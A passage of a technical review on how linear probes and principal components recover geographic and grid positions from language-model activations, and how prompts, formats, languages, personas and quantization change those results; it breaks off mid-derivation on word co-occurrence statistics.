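Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, found that putting a question before the name changed what could be read out. They tested 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the 1,000 most populous municipalities in metropolitan France. Each prompt was either the name alone or a question in English or French, such as "Where is the city of La Rochelle?" or "What are the geographical coordinates of the city of La Rochelle?" Both questions end with the name, so all the earlier words can affect how the model represents it.

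Decoupes and Guille made two measurements. First, they trained linear probes on 100 of the towns, using the final layer's activation at the last token of the name, and measured the distance between predicted and true locations for the other 900. Second, they collected the coordinates that the models wrote in reply to the third prompt.

The probes had consistently smaller errors with both questions than with the bare name. The request for coordinates generally worked best, especially in French, although Llama-3.1-8B was an exception.

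The apparent conflict with Gurnee and Tegmark may come from the names. Nice, Tours and Lens are sizeable French towns, but at the start of a text each word could mean something else. "The city of" shows that the word names a town, and a question in French also suggests a place in France. The prompts may therefore have helped by identifying the name as a town rather than by asking for its location. A prompt such as "My sister likes the city of" would test this, because it identifies the name as a town without asking where it is.

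The size of the probes' training sets could also explain the difference. Gurnee and Tegmark's world probes were trained on about 31,700 places, enough to find latitude even where it accounts for little of the variation between activations. A probe with thousands of weights and only 100 examples does well only if latitude accounts for much of that variation. A question that increased location's share of the variation, without adding any information, would help the French probes a great deal and the world probes hardly at all.

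Decoupes and Guille also used only the last layer, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison covers all layers. The last layer's output at the name goes directly into predicting the next token, and that prediction is more likely to involve location after a question about coordinates than after a bare name. Testing the French prompts at the middle layers, with more training towns, would show which of these differences matters.

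Written answers can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the representation at the place name. The best model, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B (before any training to follow instructions), was off by 87 km on average. Some Mistral and Llama models failed to give negative longitudes, which put towns in Brittany as far east of the Greenwich meridian as they are west of it. For La Rochelle, a little over 1° west of Greenwich, losing the sign moves the town by about 180 km. A model with an accurate internal map could still make this mistake. Decoupes and Guille excluded any version of a model if they couldn't extract coordinates from more than a quarter of its answers. Unusual characters in the smaller models' output sometimes cut coordinates off at the whole degree, particularly with French prompts.

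They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. Among the larger models, the base versions mostly gave more accurate answers. Below 7 billion parameters, only the tuned versions produced usable answers. The probes did better on base than on tuned Llama models but about equally well on both kinds of Mistral and Qwen, apart from the first version of Mistral-7B. Decoupes and Guille suggest that tuning may have kept the geographic information in Llama but made it less linear, or may have weakened the information itself. A nonlinear probe could help decide between these explanations.

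Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, was more consistently harmful. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 always made the probes worse. The models with 70 and 72 billion parameters fit on the available hardware only in 4-bit form, and their probes performed no better, and sometimes worse, than those for 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The models' answers also got worse, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models gave too many unusable answers to score. Comparing prompts across models can therefore be misleading if only some of the models are quantized.

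### Does a geographic probe transfer?

Decoupes and Guille, too, appear to have fitted a new probe for each prompt. There seems to be no published test that trains a probe for the coordinates of real places under one prompt and applies it unchanged under another, whether the second is a question, a persona, a fictional setting or a sentence in a different language. The test would not take much work, because Gurnee and Tegmark have released their data and code. One could fit a probe on bare names, freeze its weights and run it on the same held-out names after each of their prompts. Reporting R² with and without each prompt's mean subtracted, along with the rank correlation, would show whether a failure was due to a shift.

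The closest study of personas is about dates. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to play historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, then asked about other events. They fitted linear probes to predict the relevant year. One experiment used questions about the terms of US presidents, and another used questions about the release of artworks. Errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in years.

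| Questions | Model | Error, no role | Error, in a role | Rank correlation, no role | Rank correlation, in a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents | Llama | 2.6 | 10.8 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Presidents | Gemma | 2.2 | 5.4 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Artworks | Llama | 7.3 | 7.7 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Artworks | Gemma | 8.2 | 8.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

For the presidents, the order of the years barely changes, but the error grows two- to fourfold. Bai and colleagues infer that a role adds an offset to the model's representation of time. Whether the results support this depends on how they fitted the probes, which their description leaves unclear. They trained "under both" conditions, which could mean one probe for each condition or one for both together. If each condition had its own probe with an intercept, the intercept would absorb a constant offset and the error would not grow. The error could grow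 if both conditions shared one probe, or if the probes had no intercept (the formula in the paper shows none).

It could also grow if each character shifted the dates by a different amount. This would be the same problem as with the random tokens, because the text before the question varied between examples and the test used characters who were not in the training data.

The effect on artworks is much smaller, less than a year for either model. A stricter prompt, which told the model to know nothing from after its character's death, raised the error on artworks to 8.2 years for Llama and 9.3 for Gemma.

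Another of their probes shows that a persona can make information harder to decode even when the probe is trained under that persona. They trained classifiers to tell from Llama's activations whether a historical figure was dead or alive. Accuracy was close to 100% after "Tell me something about" and the figure's name, but levelled off at about 85% after "You are" and the name. This may be because the persona contradicts the fact being decoded. Playing Marilyn Monroe gives a model a reason to treat her as alive, but no obvious reason to represent the location of Los Angeles differently.

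Probes for truth have been tested for transfer across prompts, with mixed results. Probes for places have not had this test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tracked the scores of probes that separate true statements from false ones while models adopted historical personas. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning all made the models speak in character without substantially changing the probe scores. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained without an instruction to judge whether a statement was correct did not work consistently once that simple instruction was added. For factual questions, the weights of probes trained with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular. Probes for arithmetic transferred better.

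Perpendicular probe weights alone do not prove that the code has changed, since different weights can fit the same activations equally well. The failed transfer is stronger evidence that it has. It gives some reason to doubt that a probe trained on bare place names would work after a question, because locations are facts to recall, as in the tasks where transfer was worst. The parallel is loose, though, because an instruction to judge correctness changes what the model has to work out about a statement, whereas a city's location stays the same regardless of the question.

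Finding that a probe works well when refitted in each language would be little evidence that a probe trained on one language works on another. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) distinguishes similar geometry from aligned coordinates. Two languages have similar geometry if the distances between concepts are alike in both. They have aligned coordinates if the same directions carry the same information, so that a probe trained on one language works on the other without refitting. In the paper's mathematical model of language learning, a structure shared by both languages is enough to produce similar geometry, but alignment also requires text that mixes the languages. If a share ε of the material switches language and the training set has P examples, the signal that aligns the two languages' representations is of order εP. If ε is halved, the model needs about twice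 as many examples to get the same signal.

By this account, a model could have equally good maps of France in English and French, and a probe trained on one language could still fail on the other. Decoupes and Guille's data would allow a direct test, since they asked about the same towns in both languages.

Existing evidence on real models is indirect. The four models in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* processed facts about cities in similar layers whatever the language of the prompt, but representations in the same layer can point in different directions. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, researchers blended the activations from two languages, and most of the models answered with an accuracy between those for the two languages alone. If the two languages used unrelated representations, blending them would probably have lowered accuracy below that of either language.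 However, the task was to name a city, and a model can do that using a representation of the city's identity, even if latitude has a different direction in each language.

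## Does the same code serve when a layout is described in another format?

Martorell described the same small grid to Llama-3 models in six formats and measured how well they navigated it. He then tested whether a probe trained to decode grid positions in one format also worked on activations from another. Nobody seems to have transferred a coordinate probe for real places between prompts.

### One grid, six descriptions

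Each trial starts with an agent and a goal at least two steps apart on a 5×5 grid. The model reads a description of the grid and replies with UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. The agent moves, and the model gets the new state along with all earlier states and moves. This continues until the agent reaches the goal or has taken ten steps. A move is correct if it leaves the agent fewer steps from the goal.

The formats fall into three classes, with two versions of each. In the examples below, which are not in Martorell's own wording, the agent is in column 1, row 3 and the goal is in column 4, row 0, counting from 0 at the top left.

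Coordinates (JSON, a common format for structured data, or chess notation):

```
{"agent": [1, 3], "goal": [4, 0]}
```

A drawn grid (made of symbols or words):

```
. . . . G
. . . . .
. . . . .
. A . . .
. . . . .
```

Prose (organised by row or by column):

```
The agent is in the second cell of the fourth row.
The goal is in the last cell of the first row.
```

Coordinates and a drawing of the same layout contain the same information but require different work. With coordinates, the model only has to compare two pairs of numbers. The model reads a drawing as a single sequence of tokens, in which the cell above the agent comes a whole row earlier, so it has to work out which cells share a column.

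Martorell ran 100 trials per format with each of six models. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON coordinates and 30% with the symbol grid, its best format outside the coordinate class. It succeeded in less than 20% of trials with the word grid and the column-by-column prose, not far above the roughly 10% success rate of random moves. The 70- and 90-billion-parameter models exceeded 74% in every format, and the largest reached 98% with JSON.

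The scores are somewhat noisy (another 100 JSON trials with the 8B model gave 59%), but the gap between formats is much larger than the noise. The gap doesn't show whether the model represents position differently in each format. When the 8B model reads a drawing, it might represent the agent's position poorly, or it might represent it well but in a form that its later layers can't use.

### Refitted probes succeed and transferred probes fail

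For the probes, Martorell ran Llama-3.1-8B on 50 trials per format, with 3 to 10 states per trial, which gave between 150 and 500 states per format. Each probe had to predict 50 numbers for each state. Twenty-five of them mark the agent's cell (1 for the cell it is in, 0 for the others), and the other 25 mark the goal's cell in the same way. For each format and layer, he trained a separate probe on 90% of the states and tested it on the rest.

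When he tested each probe on the format it was trained on, it beat a null probe at every layer in all six formats. He trained the null probes the same way, but with the positions shuffled among the states. Position therefore passes the test for probes refitted to each format.

This test is fairly easy to pass because the activations are averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, including those that state the position. The states in a trial also have the same goal and similar agent positions, and the paper mentions no precaution against splitting a trial's states between the training and test sets. If they were split, the scores within each format would be too high.

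A more recent experiment avoids the averaging. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) probes only the last token of the prompt, so the model must have carried the layout there from earlier tokens. The probes classified each of a grid's 25 cells as free, blocked or not yet revealed. They were right for 97.9% of cells in Qwen2.5-32B and 96.3% in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 61% for always guessing a cell's most common label. They got every cell right in 79% and 72% of grids. Evenly spread errors would have given only about 59% and 39%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of grids. These results show that newer models have a readable map under one format, but they don't show whether the map has the same form under another.

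When Martorell applied the probes to other formats, R² fell sharply. The fall was much smaller between two formats of the same class, e.g. from JSON to chess notation. Scores were generally better at the last layer than on average across layers. At that layer, the best score for every format came from its own probe and the second best from the probe for the other format in its class. But only the tests within a single format beat the null model; transfers did not, even within a class.

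### How much of the failure could be a shift?

A constant shift in the activations can make R² very negative even if the code is otherwise unchanged. A large shift is likely here because a page of dots and a paragraph of prose will have different average activations, wherever the agent is.

It doesn't take much of a shift to ruin these scores. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the target for one cell is 1 in 4% of states and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Suppose a transferred probe is perfect except that it adds a constant c to every prediction. Then

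R² = 1 − c² / 0.0384

An offset of 0.2 already lowers R² to −0.04, and an offset of 0.78 lowers it to about −15, where Martorell's colour scale ends.

A shift could also explain why transfer works better within a class. Descriptions by row and by column use many of the same words, so their average activations should be close, and a probe trained on one should make smaller errors on the other. The smaller drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the two formats share a spatial code.

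Comparing a transferred probe with the null model can't conclusively show whether the probe has found a real signal. The null probe is also trained on one format and tested on another, so the shift affects its predictions too. If the shift causes large enough errors, both probes will score terribly even when the transferred probe has found a real signal. The comparison also uses only ten shuffles. By the usual method of counting, a probe that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Martorell reports values below 0.05 and even below 0.001, so he must have counted differently or made an assumption about how the null scores are distributed.

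The choice of target also limits transfer scores. Suppose the model stored the agent's column and row as two numbers, identically in all six formats. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of these numbers, so its prediction for any cell must rise or fall steadily across the grid and cannot single out a cell in the middle. The 25 cell values always sum to 1, which leaves 24 independent ways for them to vary, and the column and row account for two of these. The best possible R² for the agent's cell would therefore be 2/24, or about 0.08. A probe would do better within one format by also using clues specific to that format's wording, but those clues would fail in the other formats. The model could therefore use the same code for column and row in every format and still have low transfer scores.

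Subtracting each format's mean activation and training the probes to predict column and row would address both problems. The means would not be perfectly comparable, since the model chooses the moves and may visit different cells under different formats, but subtracting them should remove most of the shift. Training a probe on five formats and testing it on the sixth would also be informative, because the probe would have to rely on directions that work in more than one format. Training only on JSON does not favor such directions.

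*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports a similar test for a non-spatial property, whether a model has settled on an answer before writing it. Probes trained on all the prompt formats together worked, but on a format left out of training, the correlation between prediction and target was only about 0.38 to 0.44. Aligning the mean and scale of the activations did not restore the correlation and sometimes made it negative, so a simple shift was not the main cause of the failure in that task. The same may be true of the grid probes, but Martorell's scores can't confirm it.

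Another approach avoids the problem by comparing the distances between activations, which stay the same if a new format only shifts or rotates the whole code. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, looked for similarity between positions that play the same role in a maze, such as mirror-image junctions, and between positions that share the same best next move. They gave a language model different descriptions of a navigation task and found both kinds of similarity in its activations, depending on the prompt. A change of prompt can therefore alter which positions a model represents as alike, which a shift or rotation of the code would not do.

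### Units that respond under every format

Martorell also looked for individual units that track position in all six formats. A unit is one of the 4,096 numbers in the activation at one of the 32 layers, so there are 131,072 in total. This time he used the activations at the first token of the model's decision instead of the average over the prompt. For each format, he tested whether each unit was correlated with a given feature, using a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. He then counted the units that passed in all six.

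As a control, he shuffled the numbering of the units within each layer, separately for each format, and counted again. This shows how many units would pass in all six formats by chance.

| Feature | Units that pass in all six formats | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is in one particular cell | 0 | |
| Agent's x position | 448 | Far fewer |
| Agent's y position | 258 | Significantly fewer |
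| Agent is in a border cell | 373 | Far fewer |
| Chosen move is correct | 286 | 12 |

Martorell concludes that the model's spatial representation depends mostly on the format but has some abstract components. He looked for an equivalent of place cells, rat neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location, and found none that worked across formats. The model seems to track position along two axes instead.

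Finding no shared units for particular cells does not show conclusively that none exist. The agent is in any one cell in about 4% of states, or only 6 to 20 states per format, which makes it hard for a unit to pass a strict threshold six times. In some formats, no unit passed for certain cells, so those cells could not have a shared unit.

The positive results are also incomplete, because the test detects whether a unit is correlated with, say, the x position but ignores the direction of the correlation. A unit that rises as the agent moves right under JSON and falls as it moves right under prose counts as shared, even though a probe that relied on it under JSON would swap left and right under prose. If the directions were random, about 1 in 32 units, or 14 of the 448, would have the same direction in all six formats. A count far above 14 would be good evidence of a common code, but the paper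 doesn't report the count.

Some of the units for correct moves may track something other than space, such as the length of the conversation. Trials end as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so long conversations come mostly from trials in which the model kept making mistakes. A unit that responded to length could therefore predict bad moves in every format.

Martorell has some evidence that part of the model's code for grids is also used for other spatial descriptions. He gave the model 200 questions about everyday spatial situations (such as where to find a stapler in an office) and 200 questions on other subjects. The 286 units for correct moves tended to be more active on the spatial questions, whereas randomly chosen units from the same layers did not. The units for the agent's position didn't show this tendency. The position units may be useful only for grids, or the everyday questions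 may not involve anything like an x coordinate.

### Do the answers survive a change of format?

Two recent benchmarks report that models' spatial abilities depend heavily on the format of the layout description. Both measure only the models' answers, so they can't show whether the internal code changes.

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find the shortest path through a maze. They presented the mazes either as a list of connected cells, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", or as a grid of characters with # for walls. With 50 mazes of each size and an instruction to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes and 80% of the 7×7 mazes from the list, but only 34% and 16% from the grid. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods specific to each format and lack a robust model of space.

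Their results without the instruction to reason complicate this. The table gives the percentage of 5×5 mazes solved.

| Model | List, no reasoning | Drawn grid, no reasoning | List, step by step | Drawn grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |

Without the instruction, Gemini did better with the drawn grid, and no model did clearly better with the list. GPT-5-mini showed almost no difference between formats under either prompt. The list has a large advantage only when the models write out their reasoning. A list of connections suits a written search, in which the model writes down the cells it can reach from the start, then the cells it can reach from those, and so on. The gap may therefore mostly reflect how easily the model can do this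 search in text with each format.

The two formats may also differ in size. In the list, a wall is a missing connection between neighbouring cells, but in the drawn grid that Li and colleagues print as an example, each wall fills a whole cell. A 5×5 maze drawn this way needs a 9×9 grid to show every possible wall, even without the outer walls. If the drawings were enlarged like this, the models had to navigate a bigger grid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could encode the maze internally but fail to use that encoding under some formats.

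In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on their benchmark, MentalMap, which describes 100 simulated homes in eight languages and in a structured text format. The tasks range from recalling where an object is to imagining the scene from another viewpoint and updating it after a series of actions.

Averaged over nine models, scores were 24.7 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English and 20.0 points lower in Thai. On the updating tasks, GPT-4o scored 52% in English, 30% in Arabic and 62% with the structured text. Ten of the twelve models with scores for both did better on these tasks with structured text than with English, which fits the advantage of coordinates in Martorell's experiment. However, a low score in Arabic doesn't mean that a model represents rooms differently in that language, because it may have misread the description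 or written the answer in an unexpected form.

Changing the viewpoint was difficult in every language. Whenever a model scored above 40% on recalling simple facts, its score on viewpoint tasks in the same language was less than half that. Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the tasks to at least three native speakers of each language, who weren't allowed to take notes. They scored 0% on the viewpoint tasks in all eight languages. The comparison is rough because so few people took part, but it suggests that a model's failure on these tasks is poor evidence that it has no map.

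### Question forms and unseen words

Radouane and colleagues measured both answers and activations in their study of UK electoral wards. The answers changed considerably with the form of the question. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and on 72% of questions that asked it to choose between three wards, where guessing gives 33%.

The form of the question also changed what the models treated as near. Radouane and colleagues estimated the distance at which each model switched from "close" to "far". For Llama, it was 17 km with yes/no questions and 43 km with multiple choice. They suggest that the three wards offered as choices serve as reference points. A model can therefore call the same two wards close or far depending on the question format, even if its representation of their locations doesn't change.

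The probes in this study transferred to new relation words, but they identified the type of relation a question was about (direction, distance, topology or a combination), not position or whether the relation was true. Probes trained on questions with "north", "south", "close" and "within" classified questions with "east", "west", "far" and "borders" with 80–83% accuracy for the Llama and Qwen models. A probe can do this if the model represents "north" and "east" as similar words, without any information about where the wards are.

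The probes for these models were right about 76% of the time on a region left out of training. The scores for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were all between 75.7% and 75.9%, so the probes probably all got the same questions wrong.

For the three Mistral models, the probes were only 22–29% accurate on the unseen words. Radouane and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral forms weaker concepts. But these probes were only 53–58% accurate even on an ordinary random split, compared with 99.95% for the smallest Qwen model. The activations were averaged over the whole question, so they included words such as "north" or "far" that reveal the type. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can probably distinguish these words, so a technical problem with fitting the probes, perhaps due to the scale of Mistral's activations, is a more plausible explanation.

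### Training a model on a new format for locations

The format may matter more if a model learns its geography through it. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* compares five ways of giving a location to a model during fine-tuning on Airbnb descriptions from Los Angeles and London:

- the number of a grid cell
- a geohash, a short code such as "gcpugf00y" in which places with the same first characters are in the same area
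- the coordinates as text
- a continuous encoding, in which a separate network turns the coordinates into a vector that takes the place of a token
- the text coordinates followed by the continuous encoding.

Coordinates written as text can look very different even when two places are close. The latitudes 33.999999 and 34.000001 are about 20 centimetres apart but differ in every digit except the first. A model can't tell distance from cell numbers unless it learns how the cells are arranged. The continuous encoding is designed to preserve distance and direction.

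Two of the paper's comparisons use the models' activations, and one of them groups the activations by similarity. Before fine-tuning, these groups showed little spatial organisation. After training on cell numbers, they were still fragmented on the map, and training on geohashes or text coordinates produced regions with many isolated patches. The continuous encoding produced the most connected regions. The difference was clearest for gpt-oss-20b, which formed no coherent regions from text coordinates.

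The maps may partly reflect the input. Neighbouring points have similar continuous encodings, so their activations could be similar even if the model had learned nothing about the city. Giving the continuous encoding to a model before fine-tuning would show how much of the pattern comes from the input alone, but the models without fine-tuning received text coordinates instead.

This objection does not apply to the other comparison, because every model received the same kind of prompt. That comparison probes the models for the coordinates of places described in words. The advantage of the continuous encoding over text coordinates appeared mainly in the middle and later layers. The format used in training can therefore affect how easily a probe can recover a position, even when the prompt does not contain that format.

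The format also had a small effect on what the models wrote. They described places in parts of each city that were absent from the fine-tuning data, and the researchers scored each description's similarity to the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. The continuous encoding scored higher than text coordinates for all three models in both cities, by 0.002 to 0.020. For places in the training data, text coordinates scored higher in five of the six cases. Text coordinates identify a known place exactly, which helps a model recall its description but gives it little information about the neighbouring streets.

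These results come from separately fine-tuned models, each with its own probes. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* doesn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another, or whether a single model uses the same code for a location given as text and as a continuous encoding.

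## Is spatial structure found in the leading principal components?

A probe finds the direction that best predicts latitude, even if the activations vary little along it. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using latitude. Its results therefore also depend on everything else that makes the activations differ, including the prompt.

### Computing the components

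Start with a table of activations that has one row per place. Subtract the average row from every row and call the result B. With n places, the covariance matrix is

S = BᵀB / n

The principal components are the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions v that satisfy

S v = λv

Multiplying a principal component v by the covariance matrix S scales it by a factor λ, called the eigenvalue, but leaves it on the same line. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the activations along v. The component with the largest eigenvalue comes first, and each component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

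Suppose three things affect the activations independently, each along a direction perpendicular to the others. Prompt wording contributes a variance of 9, the type of place (city, lake or building) contributes 4, and latitude contributes 1. The order of the principal components depends on which activations the researcher includes in the analysis.

| Activations analysed | Variance from wording | Variance from type | Variance from latitude | Rank of latitude | Latitude's share |
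|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All places, all prompts | 9 | 4 | 1 | Third | 7% |
| All places, one prompt | 0 | 4 | 1 | Second | 20% |
| Cities only, one prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | First | 100% |

The model represents latitude identically in all three cases, but a probe restricted to the top two components would have an R² of 0 in the first case and 1 in the other two. To test whether changing the prompt makes a spatial code less prominent, a researcher should compute the components separately for each prompt, using the same places.

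Leading components sometimes capture differences unrelated to location. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) analysed Gemma 2 2B's activations for the names of US states. The first component mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, so the researchers left it out of their maps.

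*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) studies small transformers that were given cities only as ID numbers. It reports that cities whose IDs began with a zero formed separate clusters, and it excludes them from the analysis. The prefix that specified the task had a negligible effect on the representations of the cities. This directly tests the effect of context, but the models learned only a few tasks with fixed prefixes, which vary far less than ordinary prompts.

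The leading components also depend on which places are included. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset is weighted towards well-known places in English-speaking countries, so its leading components may partly reflect differences within those countries. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, caution that methods like principal component analysis optimise particular statistical properties, and that the results don't always match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

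### Probes on the largest components

Gurnee and Tegmark reduced each Llama-2 activation to its coordinates on the k largest principal components and trained probes on those k numbers. These probes had 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights, so they had much less capacity to memorise the training data.

As k increased, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model represents space explicitly. They argue that location accounts for enough variance to be in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs more weights only to convert the model's own coordinates into latitude and longitude. They also found that the first several components separated different types of place, which explains why a probe needs more than a few components. The second row of the table above shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

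However, rank correlation would rise faster than R² even if the two measures contained exactly the same information. Suppose the predictions and the true latitudes are normally distributed with a correlation of r, and the predictions have the right scale. Then

R² = r², and rank correlation = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

| Correlation r | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
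| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The rank correlation is close to r, while R² is the square of r, so it would be fairer to compare the rank correlation with the square root of R². Gurnee and Tegmark's argument depends on a gap remaining after this adjustment, and they don't report one.

A high rank correlation also doesn't require a detailed map. If the top dozen components identified only the continent, a probe could predict the continent's average latitude for every place in it. Those predictions would correctly order most pairs of one European and one African place by latitude, but they wouldn't distinguish between places on the same continent.

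The experiment therefore shows that information related to location is among the larger sources of variation between place names, but not that latitude or longitude is itself a leading component. It also doesn't test persistence, because Gurnee and Tegmark don't compare the components under different prompts. They could do this with their existing activations by plotting the same curves for bare names, names after a question and names after random tokens.

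### How word statistics can produce a map

Karkada and colleagues propose an explanation for why geography would appear in the leading components. Their theory covers static word embeddings, where the mathematics is tractable, and they then check whether language models show the same patterns.

The theory starts from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together, in this case within 16 words of each other. If the words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the excess as

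Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 for independent words, 2/3 for words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, and −2 for words that never occur together.

Algorithms such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these values, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ. The geometry of the word vectors therefore follows from the eigenvectors of M. Each component of the word vectors is an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

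Next comes the main assumption. For words that name places or dates, M depends only on how far apart they are:

Mᵢⱼ = C(distance between i and j)

Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount leaves M unchanged. Similarly, shifting a wave gives another wave of the same length, so when the words are evenly spaced around a ring, the eigenvectors of M are waves. If C falls smoothly with distance, the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first.

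A line of four evenly spaced towns shows what this looks like when there are ends. Suppose M is 1 for a town with itself and halves with each step:

```
1      1/2    1/4    1/8
1/2    1      1/2    1/4
1/4    1/2    1      1/2
1/8    1/4    1/2    1
```

After subtracting the average word vector, three components remain. The table gives each town's value on them, up to a constant factor.

| Component | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
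|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 52% |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 29% |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.375 | 19% |

The first component puts the towns in the right order, although the calculation did not use their positions. It places the end towns slightly too close to the towns next to them, since equally spaced towns would have values in the ratio 3, 1, −1, −3. A probe that uses only this component has a rank correlation of 1 and an R² of 0.98. The second component separates the end towns from the middle ones and does not improve the prediction of position. When it is plotted against the first, the towns form an arch. Adding the third component raises R² to exactly 1.

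If the line closes into a ring, so that town 4 is next to town 1, the two largest components are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Each accounts for 43% of the variance. Plotting one against the other puts the towns in order at the corners of a square. With more towns, the square becomes a circle. This explains why the months of the year form a circle in the activations of many models.

The same reasoning applied to a map gives a curved sheet. The leading components are usually broad gradients, such as east to west and north to south, followed by more complicated patterns that rise and fall over shorter distances. The edges are distorted, even in grids. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the grids that models learn from a prompt may arise in a similar way.

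### Why R² lags behind

The theory gives another reason for R² to rise slowly as a probe uses more components. Long waves locate a place only roughly, so the probe needs shorter waves to correct the remaining errors. This is a concrete version of Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that the probe is converting between coordinate systems.

Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error for an idealised grid that wraps around at its edges and has a very large number of points. With the top k components of a two-dimensional map, the best linear probe satisfies

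1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / (√(k/π) − √2/2)

This guarantees an R² of at least 0.51 for k = 12 and at least 0.88 for k = 100. When k is large, halving the upper bound on the error takes about four times as many components on a map but only twice as many on a line.

These figures show that a slow rise in R² is compatible with a good spatial code, since a dozen components would be too few for precise coordinates even in a system that represented only a map. They can't be used to predict the scores for Llama-2, however, because they apply to vectors that contain only spatial information. Real activations also differ by type of place, spelling and much else.

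### Do language models show the same waves?

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors they trained on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. For months and for historical years, M did depend mainly on the interval between the two dates, and it fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The symmetry was not perfect, and the curve formed by the years had kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years.

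For geography, they constructed a theoretical version of M from the distances between the centres of the 48 contiguous US states. They compared its leading eigenvectors with the leading components of three models: the Wikipedia word vectors, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and Gemma 2 2B. Once they had removed Gemma's tokenization component, maps of the components showed similar broad gradients in all of them.

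This agreement is only qualitative. Karkada and colleagues compared the maps by eye and also chose the two constants of the theoretical matrix by eye, though they report that the patterns hardly depend on these constants. Principal component analysis also often produces smooth waves when neighbours in the data resemble each other. In population genetics, for example, nearby populations tend to have similar frequencies of gene variants. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) note that this similarity creates periodic shapes in maps of the components, which researchers can mistake for traces of specific migrations. The waves in Gemma are evidence that neighbouring states have similar activations, but many causes could produce that similarity.

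The geographic test also used only one prompt, "The location of the US state", followed by the state's name. Because the prompt mentions location, it may have made geography more prominent. A prompt such as "The governor of the US state" would show whether the gradients stay in the leading components when the text is about something else.

Months, however, were tested with two prompts. When Gemma received only the name of a month, most of the months formed a circle, but May was out of place in every layer, presumably because "may" is also a common verb. When the name followed "The month of the year is", May moved towards its proper place over successive layers. Context therefore changed the position of the one ambiguous name, but the circle was visible with both prompts. Place names such as Nice or Reading might behave like May. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover such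 effects because static word embeddings don't adapt to context.

### Removing the co-occurrences

If the circle of months came only from how often months occur near each other, deleting that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set M to 0 for every pair of months, as if the months occurred together only by chance, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out when computing the components.)

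The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose word i is most common at time of year tᵢ, so that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is a bump centred on zero. If the time of year is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

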